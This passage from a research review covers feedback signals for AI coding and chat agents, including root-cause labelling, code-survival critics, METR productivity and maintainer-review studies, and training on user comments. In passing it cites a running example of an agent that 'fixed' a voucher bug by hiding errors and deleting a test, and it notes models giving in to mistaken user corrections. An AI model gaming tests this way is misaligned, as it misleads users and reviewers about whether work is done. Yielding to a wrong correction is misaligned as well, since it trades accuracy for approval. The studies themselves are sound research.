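These annotators never choose the same step, yet their weighted kappa is 0.97. *Failure as a Process* reports a weighted kappa of 0.94 but doesn't specify the weights or how often annotators matched exactly, so this figure can't be compared with the students' 40.3%. Its unweighted kappa of 0.83 measures agreement on the type of error, such as a false assumption or missing knowledge, not its location.

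The annotators may also have anchored on Claude's draft, meaning they stayed close to an answer they had already seen. If the draft named a plausible but wrong step, both annotators had a reason to accept it, and their shared mistake would count as agreement. *Failure as a Process* doesn't report how often people overruled the draft, and even that figure would be hard to interpret, since people could accept a draft because it was right or because it was convincing. The direct test would be to have other people label some of the same runs without a draft. The *LongRCA Bench* students also had help from a model, but its summaries didn't identify a wrong step, so two students had no common answer to copy.

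*Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016), a linguistics project, guarded against careless approval by marking every existing label. Reviewers had to either erase the mark to approve the label or write an alternative after it. This forces reviewers to look at each label, but a persuasive label can still influence them.

The shorter, single-agent runs and the weighted measure could explain most of the gap without anchoring. But since nobody measured anchoring, we can't conclude from the high kappas that people would find the same root cause on their own. *OSWorld-Pro* banned language models and still reports high agreement, though its annotators judged each step's progress and didn't have to explain a failure.

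### What happens in training when the blame is wrong

Penalising only the root-cause step is an appealing way to assign credit within a run because it spares the sound steps, but it works only if the right step has been labelled.

Suppose an agent must complete five steps correctly to plan a trip. At step 3, it records the hotel price correctly only 40% of the time, but it does better on the other steps. In one failed run, it misreads the price and does everything else well. Suppose also that a penalty halves the odds of the agent repeating the penalised action. Penalising step 3 cuts the odds of misreading the price from 60 to 40 to 30 to 40, so the chance of recording it correctly rises from 40% to 57%. If the label instead blames step 4, the budget calculation, the odds of getting that step right fall from 80 to 20 to 40 to 20, or from an 80% chance to 67%.

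| Chance of doing the step correctly | Before training | Blame on step 3 (correct) | Blame on step 4 (wrong) | Blame on all five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find flights | 95% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 2. Find a hotel | 95% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 3. Record the price | 40% | 57% | 40% | 57% |
| 4. Calculate the budget | 80% | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| 5. Write the itinerary | 95% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| **All five** | **27%** | **39%** | **23%** | **28%** |

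Training on the wrong label leaves the agent misreading prices as often as before and makes it worse at arithmetic. Blaming all five steps would have been better. That achieves little here, but the sound steps also occur in successful runs, where they earn rewards, so their penalties tend to cancel out over many runs.

Imperfect labels can still be useful. If annotators blamed step 3 in 63% of such failures and step 4 in the rest, one penalty would raise the average success rate to 33%, about half the gain from perfect labels. Training would make the agent worse if label accuracy fell below 28%. These figures depend on the example's invented numbers, and *LongRCA Bench* includes no training experiment that could supply real ones. Systematic mistakes are a greater danger because more data won't remove them. If annotators regularly blame the step where a problem becomes visible, the agent is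 repeatedly penalized for sound work on bad inputs. Feedback on a user's whole session poses the same problem over more steps.

### Automated attribution

*LongRCA Bench* also tested six automated methods for finding the root cause, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best was the paper's own method, RCTA, which summarises the log in segments, picks out suspicious steps and retrieves their original text. It then checks whether an earlier instruction already contained the error. RCTA found the labelled step in 24.1% of the 1,140 runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. The next best method found the exact step in 13.2%. With stronger models, RCTA reached up to 31.5% on a subset of 200 runs.

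All these scores measure agreement with the human labels, so a method that found a better explanation than the experts would lose points. A fairer benchmark is how often the students agreed with each other. On the 294 runs that several students labelled, RCTA matched a randomly chosen student's label 23.5% of the time on average, while two students matched each other in 40.3% of pairs. RCTA is therefore clearly worse than a student, but by much less than the gap between 24% and a perfect score. RCTA also beat the other five methods in all 10,000 random selections of student labels, so the labels are good enough to identify the best of these methods even though many are disputed.

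RCTA also tends to answer too late when the root cause is an instruction to another agent. Its guesses in these cases came an average of 24 steps after the labelled step. A systematic mistake like this would do harm in training, though the result comes from only 41 runs.

Finding the error while a run is still going is harder. In *Failure as a Process*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the beginning of each run and judged whether the agent had already passed the point of no return. At best, it caught 28.8% of the cases in which the agent had passed that point. It flagged the run before that point in fewer than one in ten failed runs.

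Some researchers avoid human judgements of blame. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues make labels by replaying runs with changes and by planting errors. If changing one step turns a failure into a success, that is better evidence than an annotator's guess about what would have happened. However, replays take computing time, and an agent may succeed on the second attempt by luck. Researchers know exactly where a planted error is, but planted errors may be easier to find than the ones agents make on their own.

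## Ratings, merged code and expert review of coding agents

Users of coding agents give implicit feedback when they merge, rewrite or discard the agent's code. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such decisions to train a critic model that predicts whether a run succeeded. Their data come from 38,241 real conversations between users and OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents.

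### What happened to the code

Few users rate an agent's work, although their ratings would be the obvious label. Those who do usually wait until the end of the conversation, so the rating doesn't show which of the agent's actions pleased or annoyed them. It may also reflect a first impression or an accidental click. In the voucher example, the developer could give the top rating when the checkout works and discover the deleted test a week later.

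Wang and colleagues instead tracked what happened to the code. They split the conversations into 151,837 segments, about four per conversation. Each segment starts with a user's request and ends when the agent reports that it has finished. A follow-up request, such as "put the test back", starts a new segment.

Developers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request. The simpler label is whether someone merged the pull request (accepted it into the shared code). It covers 9,750 segments, or 6%. But every segment that contributed to a pull request gets the same label, even if the user threw out that segment's code before merging the rest.

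*Code survival* is more specific. It is the share of a segment's lines that are still present in the merged change. If *C<sub>i</sub>* is the set of commits made in segment *i*, then

$$\text{survival}_i=\frac{\sum_{c\in C_i}\text{lines of } c \text{ in the merged change}}{\sum_{c\in C_i}\text{all lines of } c}$$

Suppose the agent makes two commits in a segment. The first adds 40 lines, of which 30 remain in the merged change. The second adds 10 lines, and the user removes them all. Survival is (30 + 0) / (40 + 10), or 0.6. Only 5,349 segments, or 4%, have a survival label, because the researchers had to link each commit to a segment and left doubtful cases unlabelled.

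The formula counts added and modified lines but not deleted ones, so deleting the test in the voucher example has no effect on survival. If a hurried reviewer merges that fix without changes, it scores a perfect 1. Good code can score 0 if the user moves it to another file. The measure stops at the merge, so a bug that appears a month later doesn't lower the score. Wang and colleagues use survival as a signal to learn from, not as proof that the code was correct.

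### Filling in the other 96%

To learn from the segments with no survival label, the researchers described every segment by 24 features. Thirteen are faults in the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's reply, including its overall tone and whether the user corrected the agent, complained or asked it to undo something. Two cover technical failures such as a network outage. Language models proposed features from a sample of runs, and experts merged and refined them.

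OpenAI's o3 model then labelled the features of every segment. It was given the run and the user's next message, if there was one, but not what happened to the code. The critic, a much smaller model, was trained to predict both the features and the outcome. Training corrected its feature predictions on every segment, but its success predictions only on segments with a known outcome. Learning to detect features such as skipped tests and misunderstood requests is meant to reduce the number of outcomes the critic needs to learn which segments succeed.

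The researchers measured the critic with AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The critic's average AUC was 0.78 against o3's labels for the agent's faults and the technical failures. This score measures agreement with o3, and a person reading the same segment might disagree with both models.

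### How well the critic predicted success

The table compares versions of the critic. The AUC column shows how well each version predicted the real outcome it was meant to predict. The last column shows how often it picked a successful attempt from eight attempts at a benchmark task.

| Training data | AUC on real outcomes | Success when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks only | 0.45 (survival), 0.48 (merge) | 45.6% |
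| Merge labels | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge labels and features | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival labels | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival labels and features, success = all lines survive | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival labels and features, success = at least half survive | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Survival labels and features, predicting the exact share | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Critics trained only on benchmarks, where success means passing automated tests, were no better than guessing at predicting which real work people would keep. The F1 score would have been misleading here. The benchmark critic scored 0.85 on merges because it called nearly every segment a success, and about three-quarters of the test segments were successes.

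Training on real outcomes clearly helped, but the evidence that the features helped predict those outcomes is mixed. Adding them lowered AUC for merges, and only the strictest of the three versions trained on survival did better than survival labels alone. Wang and colleagues prefer survival to merges partly because its AUC was higher with the features (0.69 against 0.58), but the two labels performed almost equally without them.

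The last column uses SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each made four attempts at every task. Choosing among the attempts matters only on the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed. On those tasks, the best critic beat random choice by 15.9 points. Over all 500 tasks, it raised the success rate from 73.2% to 77.8%.

Even that gain may come only partly from judging the work. When the critic chose among four attempts by the same model, it gained only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. The version trained to predict the exact share gained slightly on each model separately, but fell 12.3 points below chance when the attempts were mixed. The most likely explanation is that the critics' scores partly reflect which model made an attempt, and that the best critic happens to favour the stronger model. Wang and colleagues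 take the same results as evidence that the features help a critic work across models.

They also tried accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5. With the best critic, this took 1.35 attempts on average and gained 17.7 points over random choice. But the benchmark-only critic gained 12.9 points this way, even though it did worse than chance when choosing from eight attempts, so most of the gain doesn't depend on real outcomes.

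A training experiment gives better evidence for the survival labels themselves. The researchers fine-tuned a coding model on 3,673 segments chosen in different ways. The original model solved 233 of the 500 tasks. It solved 231 after training on random segments, 239 after training on segments the critic had picked, and 252 after training on segments whose code had survived in full. The gain of six tasks could easily be luck, but the gain of 19 is more convincing, and it came from choosing segments by what users had kept, without the critic. Training an agent directly on accepted and rejected edits raises further problems, which belong in the discussion of approval as a reward.

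### Faults that users seem to tolerate

Wang and colleagues also compared success rates with and without each feature. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Feature | Real use | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | +1 | −21 |
| Insufficient testing | −1 | −21 |
| Insufficient debugging | +2 | −18 |
| Misunderstood request | −5 | −25 |
| Same failed action at least three times | +6 | −20 |
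| User corrects the agent | −3 | – |
| User is frustrated or complains | +1 | – |
| User asks to remove or undo work | −13 | – |

These faults strongly predict failure on the benchmark, but in real use most of them make almost no difference, and agents that got stuck in a loop did slightly better. Labelling mistakes by o3 can't easily explain the contrast, since o3 also labelled the benchmark runs. Real conversations are messier, though, and may be harder to label.

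The way people work with agents probably explains some of this. If an agent delivers half a feature, the user can ask for the other half in the next segment, and the lines from the first half still survive. Users can also fix a fault themselves and keep most of the code. Survival doesn't measure the time they spend completing or fixing the work, so it can't show that incomplete work does them no harm.

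Users' complaints are just as hard to interpret. In the 842 segments after which users expressed frustration, the code did about as well as in other segments. Only requests to undo the work had a large effect, and such a request is nearly a description of the outcome. Frustration is evidently a poor guide to what happens to the code, which raises the question of how well users can tell whether an agent has helped them.

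### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' beliefs about AI with how long their work took. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the study. Sixteen developers chose 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

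Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, which is harder to judge because nobody does the same task both ways. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

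The result applies to experts working on code they knew well with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues caution that AI could still speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

The slowdown probably no longer holds, even for experts. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

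METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

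No later study seems to have retested the gap between the gains people believe they get from AI and the gains measured. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026, it knew of no study besides the 2025 trial that had both asked people about their gains and measured them in an experiment. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew about the trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain, but two people are too few to show how far off the typical answer is.

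One way around developers' refusal to work without AI is to give it to everyone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a pilot that randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models to use on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The script's running time is a measure that doesn't rely on anyone's impression. But the experiment only compares the two models with each other, so it can't show how much either helps over working without AI.

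### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether a particular patch is good enough to merge, which is a narrower question than the one the developers in the trial had to answer. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed.

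The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their verdicts. Some patches didn't fix the problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Averaged over the five models, the share of tasks solved was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers' adjusted verdicts than when judged by the tests. METR also estimated how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

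To measure how inconsistent the maintainers' reviews were, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points.

METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept patches for 34% of tasks, the adjusted score is 50%. This treats every rejection of a human patch as a mistake and assumes that maintainers never accept a bad one. Let *q* be the true share of good patches and *f* the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad one. The acceptance rate *a* is then

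$$a = 0.68\,q + f\,(1-q)$$

With *a* = 34% and *f* = 0, as in METR's method, *q* is 50%. If maintainers accept one bad patch in ten (*f* = 10%), *q* falls to 41%. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so it is also uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. However, the conclusion that many patches pass the tests but aren't ready to merge doesn't depend on the exact correction.

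The comparison disadvantages the agents in some ways, since they had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting and feedback could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. However, METR also made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

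METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, estimated how much work such patches still need. METR staff, rather than the projects' maintainers, reviewed 15 patches by an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and judged none ready to merge. Four had passed the tests, and the reviewers estimated that these would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the average time people took on the study's tasks. All four lacked adequate test coverage, and three had poor documentation.

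The maintainers' inconsistency also matters for the OpenHands labels. A merge label usually records one decision, and if maintainers reject about a third of the patches their own projects once merged, some of those labels would change with a different reviewer. Code survival has the same weakness, because it depends on what the user or reviewer happened to change before the merge.

### An impression and an inspection

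The developers in the 2025 trial were much more critical of individual pieces of AI work than of AI's overall effect. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code, yet they believed that AI had saved them time. A developer can judge a suggestion by reading the code and running it, but to judge how much time AI saved, she has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it.

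These studies don't show that users would have approved the patches that maintainers rejected. The trial measured time, the maintainers judged quality, and none of the studies had users rate the same patches that experts inspected. That experiment would show directly how much users' ratings miss. Until someone runs it, it is safer to treat ratings as evidence of what users think of an agent, and to ask people who have read the changed code whether it is good.

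Such inspection is becoming harder to get. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that after firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton identify review as a bottleneck that keeps firms from turning faster coding into more software. If firms respond by reviewing less carefully, more code will be merged and left unchanged because nobody read it closely, making both merge labels and code survival less informative.

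## What users' written corrections are worth

Developers who never rate a coding agent still give feedback in their messages to it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to log their work with coding agents. A language model classed 45.7% of the developers' turns as a correction, a rejection or a report of a failure. Developers interrupted the agent in a further 4.5%. Most sessions still went well by an automated rating, with 87.5% scoring at least 50 out of 100 for success. Developers who write corrections such as "put the test back" are usually steering the agent rather than giving up on it.

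Users' written corrections contain more information than ratings, and users already write them. But researchers disagree about whether using their content improves a model, and the two main studies in the dispute used comments on chat models rather than agents.

### Training chat models on users' comments

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took real conversations from two public collections. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, people were mostly trying out and comparing models. In WildChat, they had free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. A negative comment could rephrase the request, say that the answer was wrong, say how to correct it, or ask for clarification. The researchers wanted to know whether a model learns more from the content of such a comment than from the mere fact that the user was unhappy. They proceeded as follows:

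1. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and picked out messages that contained a negative comment.
2. For each one, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer using the original request, the old answer and the comment.
3. For comparison, it also answered the same request from scratch, without seeing the old answer or the comment.
4. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 requests paired with one kind of answer or the other.

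The small models saw only the request during training, so they had to learn to give the improved answer on the first attempt. GPT-4 then graded them on two benchmarks, which use different scales. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for the benchmark, while WildBench's questions come from real users and are about five times as long.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, using comments | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, using comments |
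|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the comments raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four cases and lowered the WildBench score in all four. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely.

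Some of the noise probably came from the first step of the procedure, extracting the feedback, and not from the users. On conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. When it also had to separate praise from criticism, only 30% of its "negative" labels were right. Suppose a user asks for an email, likes it, and then asks for a French version. If GPT-4o-mini mistakes the second message for a complaint, the model learns to answer requests for English emails in French. People, by contrast, can recognise feedback fairly well, since two of the researchers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on how fine the categories were.

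A later training method, described in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), might reduce this problem. Follow-ups unrelated to the model's answer, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, produce almost no learning signal. The method would not protect a model from comments that are relevant but mistaken.

Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare the two kinds of answer directly. On the LMSYS conversations, the answer that used the comment won only 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the comment, and 19% when it was given only the original request. The WildChat figures were 44% and 9%.

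### Planted errors and three kinds of comment

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that comments do help and that automated graders overlook the improvement. They planted errors in answers so that they would know for certain what was wrong with each one. They started with answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty versions of each answer. One version swapped a cause and its effect, one left out an essential detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a logical condition. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. Annotators checked 64 faulty answers and confirmed that 92% were wrong.

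Gemini also wrote three comments on each error in the style of a hurried user. One explained how to fix the error, one only pointed out the problem, and one said only that the answer was wrong. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash again) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised each faulty answer with and without a comment. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the right correction and judged whether the error was gone. The comments in the table are invented for the database example.

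| Comment | Example | Errors fixed, large model | Errors fixed, small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that it is wrong | "Nope, wrong." | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | "That deletes too many accounts." | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | "Only delete the inactive ones." | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The paper's body text gives different figures for the small model, 77.9% with the full correction and 42.7% without any comment. The gain is more than 30 points by either set of figures. The two weaker comments were tried on only 400 answers each, versus 2,000 for the full correction, so the smaller differences are less certain.

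The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 comments from real conversations. The large model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. The small model resolved it in 53% of cases with the comment and 26% without.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the two revisions side by side, without the comment, and asked which was better. For the large model's revisions, Gemini more often chose the one written without the comment, by 38% to 27% on planted errors and 55% to 33% on real conversations, with the rest ties. In 205 cases, only the revision that used the comment had fixed the planted error, and Gemini picked it just 54.6% of the time. The researchers found that revisions made without a comment more often change style than content, and they think Gemini favors the more polished style.

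### How far the reply holds up

The results on planted errors are convincing because the researchers knew what the error was, the full comment was correct by design, and the automatic measure of whether an error was gone agreed well with human labels (kappa 0.81). The claim about the judge is a little less secure. It rests on the 205 cases, only a tenth of the sample, in which the two revisions differed on the automatic measure, so even a few wrong results from that measure could account for a fair share of them.

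On real comments, the same measure agreed much less with human labels, with a kappa of 0.24 on 63 revisions. If the measure and the annotator each counted about 60% of revisions as successful, that kappa means they disagreed on more than a third of them. Random mistakes would make the benefit of comments look smaller than it is, so the true benefit could be larger than 19 or 27 points.

The mistakes may not be random, however. On real conversations, a revision counts as a success if it does what the comment requested, so a model that has read the comment has an obvious advantage. If a user insists that a correct date is wrong, a model that keeps the date is marked as failing, while one that gives in is marked as succeeding. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only an approximation here. The same doubt applies to their finding that the judge overlooks most corrections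 in real conversations, because they used this measure to identify the corrected revisions.

Before the test, the researchers also used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each real comment would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, and they kept only the 47.9% that passed. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, her comment improves the recipe for her but not for most people who ask for pasta. An annotator checked 165 of these judgments and agreed with 86%. Liu and colleagues didn't filter comments this way, so if their comments were similar, many of their rewritten answers suited one person and taught the model that person's taste.

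This may reconcile the two studies better than the claim about judges does. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise the answer that a comment was about. Liu and colleagues trained models and then graded their answers to new questions, so the grader had no corrected answer to overlook. GPT-4 also gave the comment-trained models higher scores on MT-Bench, so a grader's tendency to undervalue the effect of comments can't easily explain the whole pattern. The missing experiment is to repeat the training with the personal comments filtered out and have people grade the results. That would be hard, because people struggle to compare long answers on specialised subjects. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave up their own human comparison for that reason.

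Current evidence supports using a comment to correct the answer it refers to, but the evidence for training a shared chat model on unfiltered comments is mixed at best.

### Four qualities of a useful comment

A comment on an agent's run is worth using if it is specific, correct, general and actionable. The run in which an agent fixed a shop's voucher bug by hiding errors and deleting a test can illustrate all four qualities.

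A specific comment identifies what the agent did wrong, as in "You deleted the test for negative prices." Real comments are often much vaguer. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, quote ChatGPT users who wrote only "wrong" or "The flow is not natural". They interviewed 16 regular users of chat models and grouped the obstacles to better feedback under common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. In a second study, 20 people gave more frequent and better feedback through an interface designed to reduce these obstacles, which suggests that vague comments are partly due to the software.

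How much a vague comment helps depends on what the model can work out for itself. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. On two coding benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more of the tasks when it was told only that its previous code had failed than when it made five independent attempts. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the same feedback changed the result by at most 3.3 points.

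A comment can be specific and still be wrong. A user may write "The crash comes from the currency conversion" when the agent's own script has already shown a division by zero. An agent that believes the comment will waste time and may break working code. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) includes a session in which a coding agent had finished its work and its tests passed. The simulated user saw an empty list of changes and asked three times for fresh evidence, and the agent spent its next three turns rechecking its work. It did not invent an explanation for the empty list. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even wrong ones.

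To write a correct comment, the reviewer has to know what counts as success. Yen and colleagues tested this on tasks with specialised rules, using language models to write the critiques. They measured how many of the requirements missed at first were met in the best later attempt:

| What the model received | Missed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Only the verdict that it had failed | 34.4% |
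| A critique by a model that didn't know the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that knew them | 73.8% |

The uninformed critiques were no better than trying again. A user who knows what she wants is probably more like the informed critic, at least about her own wishes, but she may know less than the agent about whether its tax calculation is lawful.

A general comment is one that would also improve the agent's work for other people, such as "Never delete a test to get the others to pass," which suits almost any software project. "Write the variable names in French" is one developer's preference, and an agent that learned it as a universal rule would annoy other users. It may still be the most useful thing for the agent to remember the next time she opens the same project, so it belongs in her stored preferences rather than in the training data for a shared model.

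*TellOnce* (2026) studies how a coding agent can use one correction to act better later, but its corrections come from simulated users. A check against five real researchers suggests that the simulation predicts when a person will want a correction better than it predicts what that person will want. It objected in 95% of the cases where a researcher had wanted a correction, but its comment matched the researcher's preference in only 67% of those cases.

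A comment is actionable if the agent can carry it out with the access it has, such as "Return zero tax when the total is zero, and put the test back." The comment "Ask the accountant whether this is allowed" may be good advice, but an agent with only a code editor and a terminal can't follow it.

Even a clear request doesn't guarantee a good revision. Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 842 revisions and found that 22% followed none of the feedback, 34% followed some of it and 44% followed all of it. In one case, GPT-5.2 received feedback that it should have declined an off-topic question about painting, but it kept answering the question through all five attempts and only changed which painting business it recommended. Some revisions that followed all the feedback still failed because they broke something that had been right. A developer therefore shouldn't judge a comment only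 by whether the next attempt succeeds.

### When politeness looks like approval

Software that extracts comments also has to determine whether the user is satisfied, and tone is an unreliable sign of that. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), a study of 70,000 customer support conversations, describes a customer who sent three civil messages about a refund, ended with "ok, thanks" and then gave the lowest rating. Other customers wrote in a neutral tone that they had given up.

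*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how much damage such misreadings can do when an agent learns from them. A small language model shopped in a simulated online store during the day, and each night it trained on the attempts that a second model had rated as approved by the user. In one attempt, the agent bought nothing, and the simulated customer said that was perfectly fine, thanked it for trying and left. The second model gave this reply the top score. On the first night, three of the five copies of the agent trained on between one and three such goodbyes, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3 out of 100 and never recovered.

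Kongsilp then built a version that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and goodbyes for success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer real acceptances (59%, down from 70%). Four of five agents did well for two weeks with this version, then declined for reasons Kongsilp could not establish. The test also overstates the improvement in reading replies, because the new instructions included an example almost identical to the goodbye that had caused the trouble. The customers were simulated and the agents were very small, so the experiment shows that the danger exists but not how common it is.

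A larger model does not easily solve this problem. The 32-billion-parameter model that supplied the training labels classified about half of the sarcastic replies as approval, although it had written those replies itself. Even perfect detection of tone would not be enough, because customers may sincerely thank an agent when they can't see that it failed to do the work. In a customer service test, Kongsilp found that such failures made up 80% of the conversations the agent learned from.

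Praise can mislead even when the tone and the user's knowledge are clear. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for answering requests the models should have refused.

Studies of coding agents handle some of these problems by looking at what happened before the message. The labelling instructions in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tell a model to consider what the person wrote and what the agent had just done, and not to rely on tone alone. A question that casts doubt on one of the agent's choices counts as a correction, even if it is polite. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) adds a "cannot judge" category to its labels for developers' messages. An error message pasted without comment goes in this category, unless the assistant's last suggestion directly caused the error, in which case it is labelled "unsatisfied".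 Leaving unclear messages unlabelled gives developers less data, but Kongsilp's first night suggests that a few wrong labels can do more harm than the missing data.

### From chat answers to agents' runs

A correct and specific comment helps a model repair its current work, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to agents. A coding agent has an advantage over a chat model because it can often test a comment before acting on it. If a user blames the currency conversion for a crash, for example, the agent can run that part of the code to check.

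It is harder to tell what a comment refers to after a long agent run than in a chat. Liu and colleagues assumed that each comment was about the model's most recent answer, though they recognise that users sometimes mean an earlier one. An agent may take 50 actions between two user messages, so if the user writes "this broke the checkout", someone still has to find the action responsible. The students in *LongRCA Bench* found this hard even with the complete log. To act on a correction, a chat model only has to replace some text, but an agent may also have to undo real changes, which isn't always possible.

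It is unclear whether users criticise agents more often than they criticise chat models. *SWE-chat* reports a high share of critical turns, but its users were early adopters and a language model labelled the turns. For chat, Sharma and colleagues cite an automated search that found feedback in 3.89% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, while Liu and colleagues, who labelled every message in a small sample by hand, found it in more than half of users' later messages in longer conversations. Such a large gap mostly reflects what the researchers counted and how they looked for it.

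None of these studies had agents redo real work with and without a real user's comment and then asked people to inspect both results. Baumann and colleagues have published much of the material needed to do this, including the comments, the agents' actions and the code that developers kept. Researchers could restart an agent just before a comment, withhold the comment in half the runs, and compare the resulting code. The project's tests would catch some differences, but researchers would need the user who wrote the comment to judge the rest, such as whether the change was the one that user had wanted.

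## Training agents on written critiques

Suppose a coding agent overwrites a configuration file without opening it, and the user writes "you should have checked the file first". To train the agent on this message, a developer could turn it into a score, such as −1 for the agent's last turn. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sentence to explain what such a score leaves out. The score records only that the user was unhappy, not that the agent should have checked the file before editing it.

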